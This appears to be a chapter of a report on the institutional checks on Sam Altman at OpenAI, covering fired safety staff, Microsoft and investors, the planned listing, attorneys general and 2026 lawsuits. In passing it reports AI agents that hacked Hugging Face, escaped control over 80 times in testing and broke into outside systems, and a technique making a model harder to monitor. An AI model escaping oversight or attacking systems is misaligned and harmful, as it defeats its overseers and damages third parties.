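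The three give more detailed accounts, each with a different reason. Korbak said OpenAI had told him, verbally but not in writing, that the problem was how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni said OpenAI no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations", and he believes it dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests. Wang said OpenAI dismissed her for opening an executive's email.

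In their letter to the Safety and Security Committee and two other OpenAI bodies, Korbak and colleagues denied any misconduct. They wrote that OpenAI had given Wang access to the executive's email for recruiting and had not removed it when she asked, and that she opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes. They also denied leaking information for a September article in The Information, which reported that a new technique might make the model Astra harder to monitor. They said the article had damaged their efforts to persuade companies to limit such techniques.

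Wang's account should be the easiest to check, because the company's IT records would show whether she asked for her access to be removed and when she reported the mistake. The dispute about Korbak and Balesni depends on what the rules were. OpenAI calls its policies on sensitive information "clear", but the three wrote that OpenAI was still developing its rules for the Hugging Face investigation while they were working on it, and that Balesni had consulted his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing documents. OpenAI may have evidence that it cannot publish without exposing the same secrets or inviting a lawsuit, but so far it has made a serious public accusation without giving any specifics.

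The letter does not accuse Altman of ordering the dismissals. But the dismissals could still weaken the board's ability to check him if employees conclude that talking to directors or outside evaluators puts their jobs at risk. The letter mentions a rumor that the three had shared a memo meant for the board. They say the rumor is mistaken and that OpenAI never raised it with them.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI dismissed in 2024, gives a similar account. In Zvi's summary of it, he sent the directors a memo about weak security after a major incident, OpenAI reprimanded him for it, and he later heard that he would have kept his job if he had not written it. OpenAI said it dismissed him for leaking information. Only his side is public in any detail, but an employee deciding today whether to warn the board has probably heard it.

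OpenAI's position implies that employees who follow the rules can keep working with evaluators as before, but Korbak, Balesni and Wang expect their former colleagues to avoid such contact because the limits are no longer clear. They also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to end its work with METR or give evaluators much less access. They asked the company to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organizations.

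OpenAI kept working with METR, one of the four outside assessors it signed agreements with in November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors and noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to admit them. But he judged that the agreements fell short of Altman's promise on 12 September to give evaluators the same kind of access as employees. The fear that evaluators would get too little access was therefore partly justified.

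Even with the agreements, it is unclear whether OpenAI's staff will speak openly to the assessors. In the Hugging Face case, the employees with the most useful information had seen strange activity weeks before anyone understood it. An assessor with access to every model could still miss a problem like that if the employee who noticed it was afraid to mention it.

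## What Microsoft and other investors can do

Altman has no authority over OpenAI's investors and cannot fire them for opposing him. Some of them also supply money and computing power that OpenAI would struggle to replace. Microsoft, the most important of them, responded to his dismissal in November 2023 in a way that helped him regain his job.

### Microsoft's part in Altman's return

During the failed removal of 2023, Microsoft had no seat on OpenAI's board and no right to appoint or dismiss anyone there. But OpenAI ran its models on Microsoft's computers, and Microsoft had a license to OpenAI's technology. That week Satya Nadella told the journalist Kara Swisher that Microsoft had everything it needed to carry on by itself if OpenAI disappeared.

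The license, the computers and the job offers were worth much more together than separately. A license to existing models loses value quickly if nobody is left to improve them. Researchers who went to Salesforce, which also promised to match their pay, would have had to start over without OpenAI's code. At Microsoft they could have continued much the same work on the same computers, with Altman still in charge. That option made the employees' threat to leave more believable, even though many of them did not want to work at Microsoft.

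There is no public evidence that Microsoft threatened to cut off OpenAI's computing power. When Nadella announced that Altman and Greg Brockman would lead a new research team at Microsoft, he also said he remained committed to OpenAI and looked forward to working with Emmett Shear, its new interim chief executive. He had little reason to be confrontational, because Microsoft's investment was safe if Altman went back, and Microsoft would get Altman and probably much of the staff if the board held out. The worst outcome for Microsoft was that the researchers would scatter among its competitors, and the job offers made that less likely.

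Microsoft had no right to choose OpenAI's directors, but Nadella also mediated in the talks about a new board. At the 2026 trial, Musk's lawyer pressed Altman about vetting the new directors with Nadella's approval. Musk was suing Microsoft too, so his lawyers had a reason to make Microsoft's role look large. The new board's membership does not suggest that Nadella dictated the names. The employees' letter had already proposed Bret Taylor, and Adam D'Angelo kept his seat although he had voted to dismiss Altman.

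In 2023, Microsoft acted as a check on the board. It could not reverse the directors' decision to remove Altman, but it put enough pressure on them that they reversed it themselves. There is no sign that it put similar pressure on Altman to answer the directors' complaints.

### How Microsoft's position has changed

After Altman's return, Microsoft received a non-voting observer seat on the board. It gave up the seat in July 2024, saying the new board had made good progress and it no longer needed the role. Competition authorities in the United States, Britain and the European Union were then examining its influence over OpenAI. An observer cannot stop a dismissal, but might have given Microsoft more than the one minute's notice it had in 2023.

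In the recapitalization of October 2025, Microsoft received about 27% of OpenAI Group, and OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing business. Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal, which had let it take OpenAI's new computing contracts ahead of other suppliers. Within a week, OpenAI had signed a $38 billion contract with Amazon.

Microsoft also gained protection from OpenAI's board. Under the earlier terms, its license did not cover AGI, and the nonprofit's directors decided when OpenAI had reached it. They could in principle have ended Microsoft's access to the newest technology by voting that it was AGI. Now an independent panel of experts must confirm any AGI announcement, and Microsoft keeps its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032 even if the panel agrees. If a future board fell out with Microsoft over Altman, it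 could no longer threaten to cut off that access by declaring AGI.

Microsoft and OpenAI loosened their ties again in 2026. *OpenAI撑起微软七成AI收入，合作背后竞争升温* (陆, 2026), an article from the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, describes an April revision that let OpenAI offer its models and products on other companies' platforms. *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset* (Malik, 2026) reported in late July that Microsoft had given up exclusive access, which may refer to the same revision. Microsoft was also preparing to rely less on OpenAI. It released seven AI models of its own in June, and *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* (Sweezy, 2026) reported that the new terms allowed it to compete with OpenAI directly.

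| Change | Effect on Microsoft's leverage over OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Gave up its observer seat (July 2024) | Lower, because it has less warning of what the directors plan |
| Received about 27% of the shares (October 2025) | Slightly higher, though the shares do not let it appoint directors |
| $250 billion Azure commitment (October 2025) | Mixed, because OpenAI must keep buying but Microsoft comes to rely on the income |
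| Lost first refusal on new computing contracts (October 2025) | Lower, because OpenAI can build up other suppliers |
| Technology rights until 2032 (October 2025) | Higher, because it can keep using the models during a dispute |
| Lost exclusivity (2026) | Lower, because customers can get OpenAI's models elsewhere |
| Released its own models (June 2026) | Higher, because it needs OpenAI less |

Microsoft has lost the most leverage in computing power. Cutting off its servers would still do great damage to OpenAI, but OpenAI could now move some of the work to Amazon and other providers.

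Microsoft would also damage itself if it carried out a threat to stop serving OpenAI, because it could lose a tenth of its sales. In the year to June 2026 it earned $24.1 billion from its agreements with OpenAI, which still owed it $6 billion at the end of that month, according to 陆. In the next quarter Microsoft made $10 billion from OpenAI, about 11% of its revenue and more than it made from Xbox, as Bishop (2026) reported in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*. OpenAI provides around 70% of Microsoft's AI revenue, according to *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI* (Corden, 2026), although the percentage depends on an estimate of the total.

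Microsoft's shares give it even more to protect. If it bought none of the new shares in the March 2026 funding round, its stake in OpenAI may have shrunk to about 23%, which would still be worth nearly $200 billion at the round's valuation of $852 billion.

The return on Microsoft's investment depends on OpenAI doing well, whoever runs it. In 2023 the quickest way to protect that investment was to bring Altman back, because the board had no successor whom the staff would accept. If the directors dismissed him now with a capable successor ready, Microsoft might do better to support the successor and keep the Azure contract running. Repeating its 2023 offer to hire all of OpenAI's staff would be far more expensive now, because the company is much larger.

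Microsoft might come to want a new chief executive at OpenAI, for instance if Altman kept moving business to Microsoft's competitors. It could tell the directors that, but it could not make them replace him.

### Many investors, each with less power

OpenAI also raises money from more investors than it did in 2023. Its March 2026 funding round drew $122 billion in commitments, according to EconoTimes' *Financial Times Reports OpenAI Seeks $20 Billion at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026). Amazon promised $50 billion, and Nvidia and the Japanese investment company SoftBank promised $30 billion each, so the three accounted for nine-tenths of the total. Amazon rents computing power to OpenAI, and Nvidia makes the chips OpenAI uses. Both earn money when OpenAI spends, so they have less reason than most shareholders to object to a chief executive who spends a lot.

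Investors have power over money they have promised but not yet paid. Amazon agreed to invest $15 billion at first and another $35 billion when OpenAI met certain conditions. The companies' announcement did not list the conditions, so outsiders cannot tell whether any concern OpenAI's leadership. Microsoft has also paid in stages, and by the end of June 2026 it had paid $11.9 billion of the $13 billion it had committed since 2019.

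SoftBank used this kind of power in 2025. It led a $40 billion funding round but could have cut the total to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year. Investors in the previous round, in October 2024, could ask for their money back if OpenAI did not restructure within two years. OpenAI completed the restructuring two months before SoftBank's deadline. The nonprofit kept control, but investors got ordinary shares. In both rounds, the known conditions protected investors' returns and did not concern Altman's job.

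An investor who wanted Altman to leave would have little reason to lead an effort to remove him. Suppose a fund owns 2% of OpenAI and thinks the company would be worth 10% more under someone else. At a valuation of $852 billion, replacing him would add about $85 billion. The fund would gain $1.7 billion, and the other shareholders would gain more than $83 billion without doing anything. The fund would also risk its relationship with OpenAI, which might leave it out of the next funding round and take a competitor's money instead. Each investor may therefore wait for another to act, even if most of them agree that he should leave.

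When many investors want to buy, OpenAI can set conditions. In its 2024 round it asked investors not to back several of its competitors. That attempt has not lasted, and Microsoft and Amazon both own stakes in OpenAI's competitor Anthropic. Microsoft reportedly gained $3.2 billion from its stake in a single quarter. An investor that would profit from a competitor's success has less to lose from a fight with OpenAI, though it might also care less about how well OpenAI is run.

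### The difficult funding round of autumn 2026

Investors gained bargaining power when OpenAI returned to them for money in September. They offered to buy at a valuation of $1.2 trillion, while OpenAI thought it was worth $1.5 trillion (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation*). By the end of the month OpenAI was hoping to raise $30 billion (Rao, 2026, *OpenAI hopes to raise $30B in new funding round*). In late October the valuation was down to $1.25 trillion, with investors from the United Arab Emirates and the investment firm Coatue leading the round (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead*). A few days later OpenAI cut its target to about $20 billion because some investors had reduced their commitments during a fall in AI shares.

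On 1 December the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had secured about $11 billion and was giving investors more time to commit. *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (Faisal, 2026) relays a financial adviser's remark that there had been "lots of arm twisting" with existing investors. None of the adviser's wealthy clients had shown interest.

Some of the difficulty has little to do with Altman. Investors had become more cautious about AI in general, and Anthropic's stock-market debut in November valued it at $1.5 trillion, below the $2 trillion first expected. OpenAI told the Financial Times that its annualized revenue had grown by more than 70% in the third quarter. But *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble* (Landymore, 2026) reports that it made an operating loss of about $13.5 billion in that quarter, and that investors were unhappy about its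 spending and how little it told them about its finances.

In September OpenAI told investors that its annualized revenue would be $50 billion, nearly $20 billion less than it had told them a month earlier. Axios reported that the higher figure counted sales through partners in full, as Anthropic's does, so OpenAI may not have been trying to mislead them. Still, the investors' complaint resembles the old board's complaint about Altman. Investors can respond more easily than the directors could, because they can decline to invest without proving anything.

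A lower valuation does OpenAI little harm by itself. To raise $20 billion, it has to sell 1.6% of the company at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, instead of 1.3% at $1.5 trillion. Failing to raise the money would be much worse. The Information reported that OpenAI is on track to burn $45 billion in 2026, and at that rate $11 billion would last about three months. OpenAI can also use whatever remains of the money from March, but outsiders do not know how much that is.

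Investors have forced founders out when a company was in trouble. In June 2017 five large investors in Uber demanded that Travis Kalanick resign as chief executive, and he did so within a day, although he and his allies controlled most of the votes. Adam Neumann of the office company WeWork also had voting control. In 2019, as WeWork prepared to list its shares, it published its finances and his business dealings with the company. Investors refused to pay close to the price it wanted, and the listing collapsed while WeWork was running short of cash. Neumann resigned as chief executive under pressure from SoftBank (WeWork's largest investor) and others.

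SoftBank is now one of OpenAI's largest investors, but OpenAI is in a far stronger position than WeWork was. OpenAI has already raised more than half of its reduced target, and the Financial Times expected SoftBank and Sequoia Capital, among others, to take part in the round. No investor has publicly asked Altman to resign. Investors would probably do so only if OpenAI ran short of cash, few others were willing to provide it, and they blamed him personally.

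Pressure from investors could also work against safety. They want OpenAI to lose less money, which it can do by cutting its spending or releasing products sooner. Altman's decisions that autumn to pause training and hold back a model were expensive. Investors with real power over him might have punished him for those decisions, which the safety committee had most reason to welcome.

### Where the planned listing stands

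In June 2026, a week after Anthropic disclosed a similar step, OpenAI filed confidentially to sell shares to the public, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Files Confidential SEC Paperwork for IPO* (2026). A confidential filing lets the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) review a company's documents before they become public. OpenAI had expected to list that year. But by the end of June it was considering a delay to 2027 because Altman wanted a valuation of $1 trillion, as Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn*.

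On 19 August the finance chief, Sarah Friar, told employees that OpenAI would be a public company in 2027, if not sooner (PYMNTS, *OpenAI CFO Tells Employees Public Debut Coming by 2027*, 2026). Three weeks later Altman ruled out 2026, saying that "given everything happening with safety" it would be "an ill-advised moment to go public" (Ma, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*, 2026). In November Brockman told a conference that OpenAI expected to be ready in 2027 (Kitson, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*, 2026). The Financial Times now puts the date in the first half of that year.

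Safety may be a sincere reason for the delay, since Altman spoke after the attack on Hugging Face and a few days before another agent escaped. But the June reports gave different reasons, including the valuation and the poor performance of SpaceX's shares after its listing. Whatever the main reason, the delay shows that investors could not make OpenAI list on its original schedule. Altman said the company felt no pressure to do so.

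Altman also used the delay to defend OpenAI's structure, telling Fortune that the company had to be able to make decisions "not obviously in the interest of our business and our shareholders". That fairly describes the Foundation's purpose, but it also means he can cite the mission when investors want something he does not, and outsiders may find it hard to tell whether the mission is his real reason.

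Waiting has become riskier for Altman. OpenAI is trying to raise enough private money to last until its listing, and two investors told the Financial Times that it may have to list below $1.25 trillion unless the mood improves. A successful listing would let OpenAI raise money from thousands of investors and depend less on any one of them. Investors such as SoftBank may therefore have more influence over Altman in the months before the listing than after it.

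### What a listing would change

Public shareholders would not be able to vote Altman out. In most listed companies, unhappy shareholders can propose their own candidates for the board, or sell to a bidder who will replace the directors. Neither would work at OpenAI while the Foundation holds the Class N stock, because the Foundation would still appoint every director.

Stock-exchange rules on independent directors might not add much either. The main US exchanges normally require a majority of independent directors, but they exempt a company if one holder has more than half the votes for directors, and OpenAI Group would probably qualify. It would still have to follow the similar rules in the California memorandum, and the exchanges would require an independent audit committee even if it were exempt.

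A share price would give the directors a daily measure of what investors think of Altman. A long fall might persuade them that he was no longer worth protecting, as happened with John Schnatter at Papa John's. A quick recovery after a dismissal would also help them keep to their decision. But investors may well think Altman is good for profits even when he is bad for the mission, so a high share price could make him harder to remove.

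Shareholders would find it easier to sue if OpenAI went public. Buyers misled by its prospectus could sue the company, its directors and Altman. Investors can already sue over fraud in a private sale, but a fall in a public share price gives thousands of people a measurable loss and a reason to sue together.

Delaware law also lets shareholders sue the directors of a public benefit corporation for failing to weigh its public purpose. In a private company, those suing must together own at least 2% of the shares, worth $17 billion at OpenAI's March valuation. Once a company lists on a national exchange, $2 million worth is enough. A few worried employees could then bring a case that only the largest investors can bring today. Winning would be difficult, because the law protects directors who made an informed decision in which they had no personal interest, unless no sensible person would approve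 of it.

If Altman committed securities fraud, the SEC could also ask a court to bar him from running any public company. It asked for such an order against Musk in 2018, after he wrote on Twitter that he had the funding to take Tesla private. Musk settled, gave up the chairmanship for three years and paid a $20 million fine, but he stayed on as chief executive.

Disclosure is the most certain gain. OpenAI would have to publish audited accounts every year and further results every quarter, which would address much of what investors complained about in the autumn. It would also have to report any deal worth more than $120,000 in which a director or senior executive had a material interest. For the first time, the public would regularly learn the terms of OpenAI's deals with companies that Altman partly owns, such as any contract to buy power from Helion.

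A listed company must also tell the public within four business days when a director leaves. If a director resigns because of a disagreement with the company that its executives know about, the company must describe the disagreement and publish any letter the director wrote about it. This rule could make the next dispute much easier to follow than the one in 2023. But it applies only to directors of the company that sells the shares. Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano sit only on the Foundation's board, so if either resigned over the safety of a model, the rule would not require OpenAI Group to explain why.

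## What attorneys general and courts can do

Investors and employees can put pressure on Altman only by withholding something OpenAI needs, but public officials can take OpenAI to court, where a judge can order it to do things he opposes. The attorneys general of Delaware and California have additional authority over OpenAI because a charity controls it.

### Why two states supervise OpenAI

A charity has no shareholders to sue its directors if they neglect its purpose, and the people it is meant to help are often too numerous or too vaguely defined to sue. American states give the job to their attorneys general. OpenAI's founders incorporated it in Delaware, so the role falls to that state's attorney general, Kathy Jennings. According to the Delaware Department of Justice, she represents the beneficiaries of Delaware's nonprofit corporations, and OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity".

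Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, has authority over OpenAI because it operates in his state. California law makes him mainly responsible for protecting charities' assets and holding charities to their founding documents. The law also covers nonprofits from other states that do business or hold assets in California, according to the memorandum between OpenAI and his office. OpenAI therefore had to satisfy both him and Delaware's attorney general before it could restructure. Neither could use their charity powers against Google or Meta, because no charity controls those companies.

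### How the plan to end nonprofit control failed

Since 2023, OpenAI's management has backed down most clearly on its plan to free the company from the nonprofit's control. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened her review on 9 October 2024, when the plan was known only from news reports. OpenAI set it out that December. The nonprofit would have received a large block of shares in exchange for giving up control, and its board, which had dismissed Altman, would have lost the power to dismiss him again.

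On 5 May 2025, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. The Delaware Department of Justice attributes the decision to "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta. The department has an interest in claiming credit, but OpenAI's own announcement also mentioned its talks with the two offices. Axios described independence from the nonprofit's board as a big part of Altman's original plan, so the decision was a defeat for him.

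Of those pressing OpenAI, the attorneys general had the most direct means of stopping the plan, because they could ask a court to block it. They might not have needed to win, since a lawsuit that lasted into 2026 could have cost the company $20 billion by delaying the plan past SoftBank's deadline.

The attorneys general kept their leverage after the May announcement because OpenAI still needed them not to object to the new plan. Jennings said she would check that the nonprofit "retains appropriate control". Her office hired its own lawyers and a financial adviser, Moelis & Company, to examine the terms. Before the deal closed that October, she and Bonta obtained commitments including the duty to put the mission first on safety decisions and the rules that keep the safety committee inside the Foundation.

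| Question | Before the restructuring | First plan, December 2024 | Result, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls the company? | The nonprofit's board | Shareholders, with the nonprofit in a minority | The Foundation, which appoints the directors |
| Can the nonprofit's board have Altman dismissed? | Yes, directly | No | Yes, by replacing the company's directors |
| What can investors earn? | Up to a cap | No limit | No limit |
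| What does the nonprofit own? | All profit above the caps | A large block of shares | 26% of the shares at closing |

Management still got much of what it wanted. It removed the caps on profit, kept tens of billions of dollars that investors had made conditional on a restructuring, and could prepare to list ordinary shares. The nonprofit gave up its claim to all profits above the caps, which would have been worth the most if OpenAI became enormously profitable.

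The attorneys general prevented OpenAI's first plan from leaving Altman answerable only to directors whom investors could elect. But they did not give the nonprofit any power over his job that it had lacked in 2023, so Robert Weissman of Public Citizen had some reason to dismiss the May announcement as "effectively a commitment to maintain the status quo", which he thought had already failed.

The two attorneys general may find it harder to do something similar again, because in 2025 OpenAI needed their cooperation and had a deadline. Now that the restructuring is finished, the company can run its day-to-day business without asking either of them for anything.

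### What California can enforce

Bonta's continuing powers come from the memorandum he signed with OpenAI. Under paragraph 19, the Foundation must also give him 21 days' notice of a new mission for the company or a move of either headquarters out of California. The paragraph doesn't mention giving up the Class N stock, but that would very probably count as a change of control.

Notice gives Bonta time to ask a judge to stop a deal before it closes, which is much easier than undoing it later, but it does not let him block the deal himself. Under paragraph 20, the three-week period does not begin until OpenAI has supplied all the material facts, and Bonta can hire experts to study the proposal at the Foundation's expense. The notice requirement does not cover Altman's ordinary decisions, and the board does not have to notify Bonta before dismissing a chief executive or deciding to keep one.

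The regular meetings cover more subjects. Under paragraph 18, OpenAI must agree an agenda with Bonta's office beforehand and give it "timely information" about its operations. This should let his staff ask about a problem before it becomes a scandal. The public gets only the yearly report on progress toward the mission, which paragraph 17 does not require to cover oversight. The company could comply by describing its scientific and charitable achievements, without disclosing how often the safety committee had withheld approval or whether any director had opposed Altman.

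If OpenAI breaks the agreement, paragraph 24 sends the dispute to the Superior Court in San Francisco. If Altman released a model that the safety committee had vetoed, for example, Bonta could ask a judge to order the company to withdraw it. The agreement sets no fine for a breach, so such an order would be the main remedy. OpenAI cannot leave the agreement on its own, because paragraph 27 requires both sides to consent in writing. However, a later attorney general could consent, or could choose not to enforce the agreement.

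Bonta could take the more drastic step of challenging the recapitalization itself if he found that OpenAI had deceived him. He agreed not to object to it on condition that OpenAI had given him accurate information and left out no material facts, and he reserved all his other rights, so he could argue that his promise no longer held. A judge would be very reluctant to undo the restructuring because investors have put more than $100 billion into the company since then, so threatening a challenge is probably more useful than bringing one.

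The signature page leaves unclear who would represent the Foundation in such a dispute. Renny Hwang signed for the nonprofit, but his title was deputy general counsel of OpenAI OpCo, the operating company. This is convenient when the charity and the company agree, but if the Foundation ever wanted Bonta's help against Altman, it would need a lawyer who did not work for Altman's company.

After the Hugging Face attack, Bonta opened a formal investigation in September 2026 and served a subpoena at the end of the month, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Less than seven weeks later he sued, accusing OpenAI in the complaint of continuing to "stonewall" him by answering subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with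 his office. Either way, the meetings and the promise of timely information had not given Bonta what he thought he needed.

### What Musk's lawsuit tested

Musk's case was the most direct attempt to have a court remove Altman. Musk, who had given OpenAI $38 million in its early years, accused Altman and Greg Brockman of unjustly enriching themselves and wanted Altman off OpenAI's board, according to Associated Press' *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). He also asked the court to undo the for-profit structure and award $150 billion that would go to charity.

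On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony, nine jurors deliberated for two hours and unanimously decided that Elon Musk had sued OpenAI too late. He had three years to bring his claims (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). Such a period usually starts when the person suing knew, or should have known, of the harm. OpenAI created its capped-profit company in 2019 and Musk sued in 2024, so he had trouble showing that he had only recently learned of the turn toward profit.

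The jury's verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it at once, saying there was so much evidence for it that she had been "prepared to dismiss on the spot". She also dismissed the claim against Microsoft. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, but the judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult because the date by which Musk should have known is a question of fact. Appeal courts seldom overturn a jury's findings of fact.

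The court therefore never decided whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed a charity, or whether a judge should remove Altman if they had. OpenAI won the case, but the court did not clear Altman of wrongdoing.

An attorney general would be in a stronger position than Musk. California generally allows its attorney general ten years to sue over the misuse of charitable assets. Unlike Musk, a state also doesn't own a competing AI company, so OpenAI would find it harder to persuade a jury that the case was about rivalry. But California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has promised not to object to the recapitalization, so he would need to find new misconduct or something OpenAI had hidden from him.

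Musk had more success getting information. Besides the testimony about 2023, his lawyers brought out the extent of Altman's investments in companies that do business with OpenAI. Brockman disclosed that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $30 billion. He also had to read to the jury from his private diary, where he wrote in 2017 that perhaps they should "just flip to a for-profit" and that making the money "sounds great and all". No board or regulator had made the diary entry public, though it does not prove what OpenAI's leaders intended years later.

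Florida's attorney general quoted the diary when he sued OpenAI and Altman two weeks after the verdict. The *OpenAI Report Card* also relied on the trial evidence for much of its case that OpenAI's leaders deal with companies they partly own. A failed lawsuit can therefore still help others hold a chief executive to account. But this check is unreliable, because very few people have both a grievance against OpenAI and the money for a three-week trial.

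### The investigations and lawsuits of 2026

In California's lawsuit of 16 November 2026, which does not rely on the memorandum, Bonta argues that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law by misleading people about how carefully it tests its models, and that its tests are a public nuisance because they endanger everyone who uses a computer network. OpenAI admitted to his investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but had made only 27 of these incidents public, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

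OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that Bonta was singling out one company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since the attack (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). His first point is fair, because other labs' models have also broken into outside systems. But his reply does not answer the charge that OpenAI told the public about only a third of its incidents.

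Bonta is asking for $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by the Foundation and one by OpenAI Group, the total would be $400,000, about what OpenAI burns in five minutes. But California courts have sometimes counted each person a company misled as a separate violation. With a million misled customers, the penalty could reach $2.5 billion for each defendant. Bonta also wants OpenAI to repay money it obtained improperly and to give up any profits from the violations.

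The court orders he is seeking could restrain Altman more than the money would. A judge who found OpenAI's testing to be a public nuisance could require it to run monitoring software on every dangerous test, or forbid some tests until an outside expert had checked how well they were isolated. Altman would keep his job but lose the final say on those tests. But a case may take years, and OpenAI releases new models every few months, so the order might concern tests that nobody runs any more by the time the court rules.

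Other states concentrated on ChatGPT's users. On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate lawsuits under their consumer protection laws, and Iowa has also sued. They accuse OpenAI of harming children and deceiving adults, and also raise the hacking incidents, according to Associated Press' *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). OpenAI said it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them. The allegations may all predate the teen version it introduced in August, although the watchdog group Common Sense Media found that some of that version's protections did not work as intended.

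Coordinated lawsuits like these can be expensive. That August, Meta agreed to pay $18 billion to settle with nearly every state over harm to young people, and promised stronger safety measures on Facebook and Instagram. A settlement that large would badly hurt OpenAI, which is struggling to raise $20 billion from investors. It would also give directors a financial reason to reconsider Altman's leadership, though the states are asking for product changes, not a new chief executive.

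The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers nationally, served OpenAI and Anthropic with demands for documents on 14 October. The agency wants to know about their safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deceptive practice, but it can obtain an order lasting up to 20 years and then seek more than $50,000 for each breach. It is hard to predict how far the FTC will go, because the companies were also starting to adopt a "self-regulatory safety framework" from President Trump, as Duball noted in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*.

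The House Oversight Committee has opened an investigation concerning Altman, and ten state attorneys general have asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to look into his business dealings before OpenAI lists its shares. The *OpenAI Report Card* cites both as signs that others are also concerned about his outside investments. The SEC does not have to act on the request, but it can ask about those investments when it reviews OpenAI's listing documents.

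### Which cases could reach Altman himself

Unlike Bonta, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, named Altman as a defendant. In the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed on 1 June in Highlands County, he asks the court to hold Altman "personally liable" for reckless and willful conduct. Florida wants up to $10,000 for each violation, plus damages, the surrender of profits and an injunction, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

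An executive is not normally liable for everything his company does. Florida must show that Altman took part in the wrongdoing or directed it, so the complaint alleges that he personally chose which ChatGPT features went into production. The Preparedness Framework may help Florida, because it leaves release decisions to him or his delegate, and he can less easily blame others for decisions he keeps for himself.

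The complaint is weaker on evidence of Altman's character. It quotes an unnamed board member who told the New Yorker that Altman had "almost a sociopathic lack of concern" about deceiving people. A complaint can include a magazine quotation, but Florida would need a witness willing to say it under oath to prove the point at trial. The state also brings its fraudulent misrepresentation claim only against OpenAI, according to ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*. Altman faces the other claims, including negligence and public nuisance.

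In September a federal judge sent the case back to the Florida court where it began (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). Two weeks later Uthmeier asked for an order that would bar OpenAI and Altman from developing AI models without guardrails from a third party, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. He also wants to keep ChatGPT from minors. The order would be the broadest restriction that any of the cases would place on Altman. OpenAI would no doubt object that a county court in Florida should not supervise research in San Francisco.

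Uthmeier has also had OpenAI under criminal investigation since April 2026 over a mass shooting at Florida State University. A criminal case is in theory the most serious threat to any executive, because a conviction can mean prison. To convict Altman, however, prosecutors would have to prove his own guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and it would be very hard to show that he was criminally responsible for what a chatbot told one of its hundreds of millions of users.

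Private citizens have also sued Altman personally. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) names him alongside three OpenAI entities in a product liability case in San Francisco. If he lost such a case, OpenAI might pay, since Delaware law lets a company cover an executive's legal costs and damages if he acted in good faith. Even if it didn't, his outside investments would let him pay a judgment that would bankrupt most people.

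| Authority | What it could obtain | How it could reach Altman |
|---|---|---|
| California | Penalties, repayments and orders on how OpenAI tests models | He is not a defendant, but could be in contempt of court if he defied an order |
| Florida, civil case | Up to $10,000 per violation, damages and limits on development | He is a defendant |
| Florida, criminal investigation | Criminal charges | Only if prosecutors charged him individually |
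| Federal Trade Commission | A long-term order, then fines for breaking it | It can name executives in its orders |
| House Oversight Committee | Testimony and documents | It can subpoena him, and refusing could lead to prosecution |
| Securities and Exchange Commission | Fines and restrictions on executives | It can ask a court to bar him from running a public company |

A court order can affect Altman even if he is not a defendant. Judges can usually enforce an order against a company's officers who know about it, so if Bonta won and Altman defied the judge, Altman could face fines or jail for contempt. The FTC can go further and bind an executive by name. After a data breach at the alcohol delivery company Drizly, it let the chief executive, James Cory Rellas, keep running businesses but imposed security duties that would follow him to later companies.

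Of these authorities, the SEC has the clearest route to ending Altman's career as a chief executive, but it would have to prove serious violations of securities law. None of the others could normally dismiss him as head of OpenAI Group, and the memorandum does not let Bonta do so.

Charity law offers another way to remove a leader. In August 2020 New York's attorney general sued the National Rifle Association, a gun-rights group, and its chief executive, Wayne LaPierre, accusing him of spending its money on himself. LaPierre had run the association for almost three decades and had defeated an internal challenge the year before. He announced his resignation in January 2024, days before the trial. A jury then found that he should repay about $4.4 million, and a judge barred him from paid work for the association for ten years.

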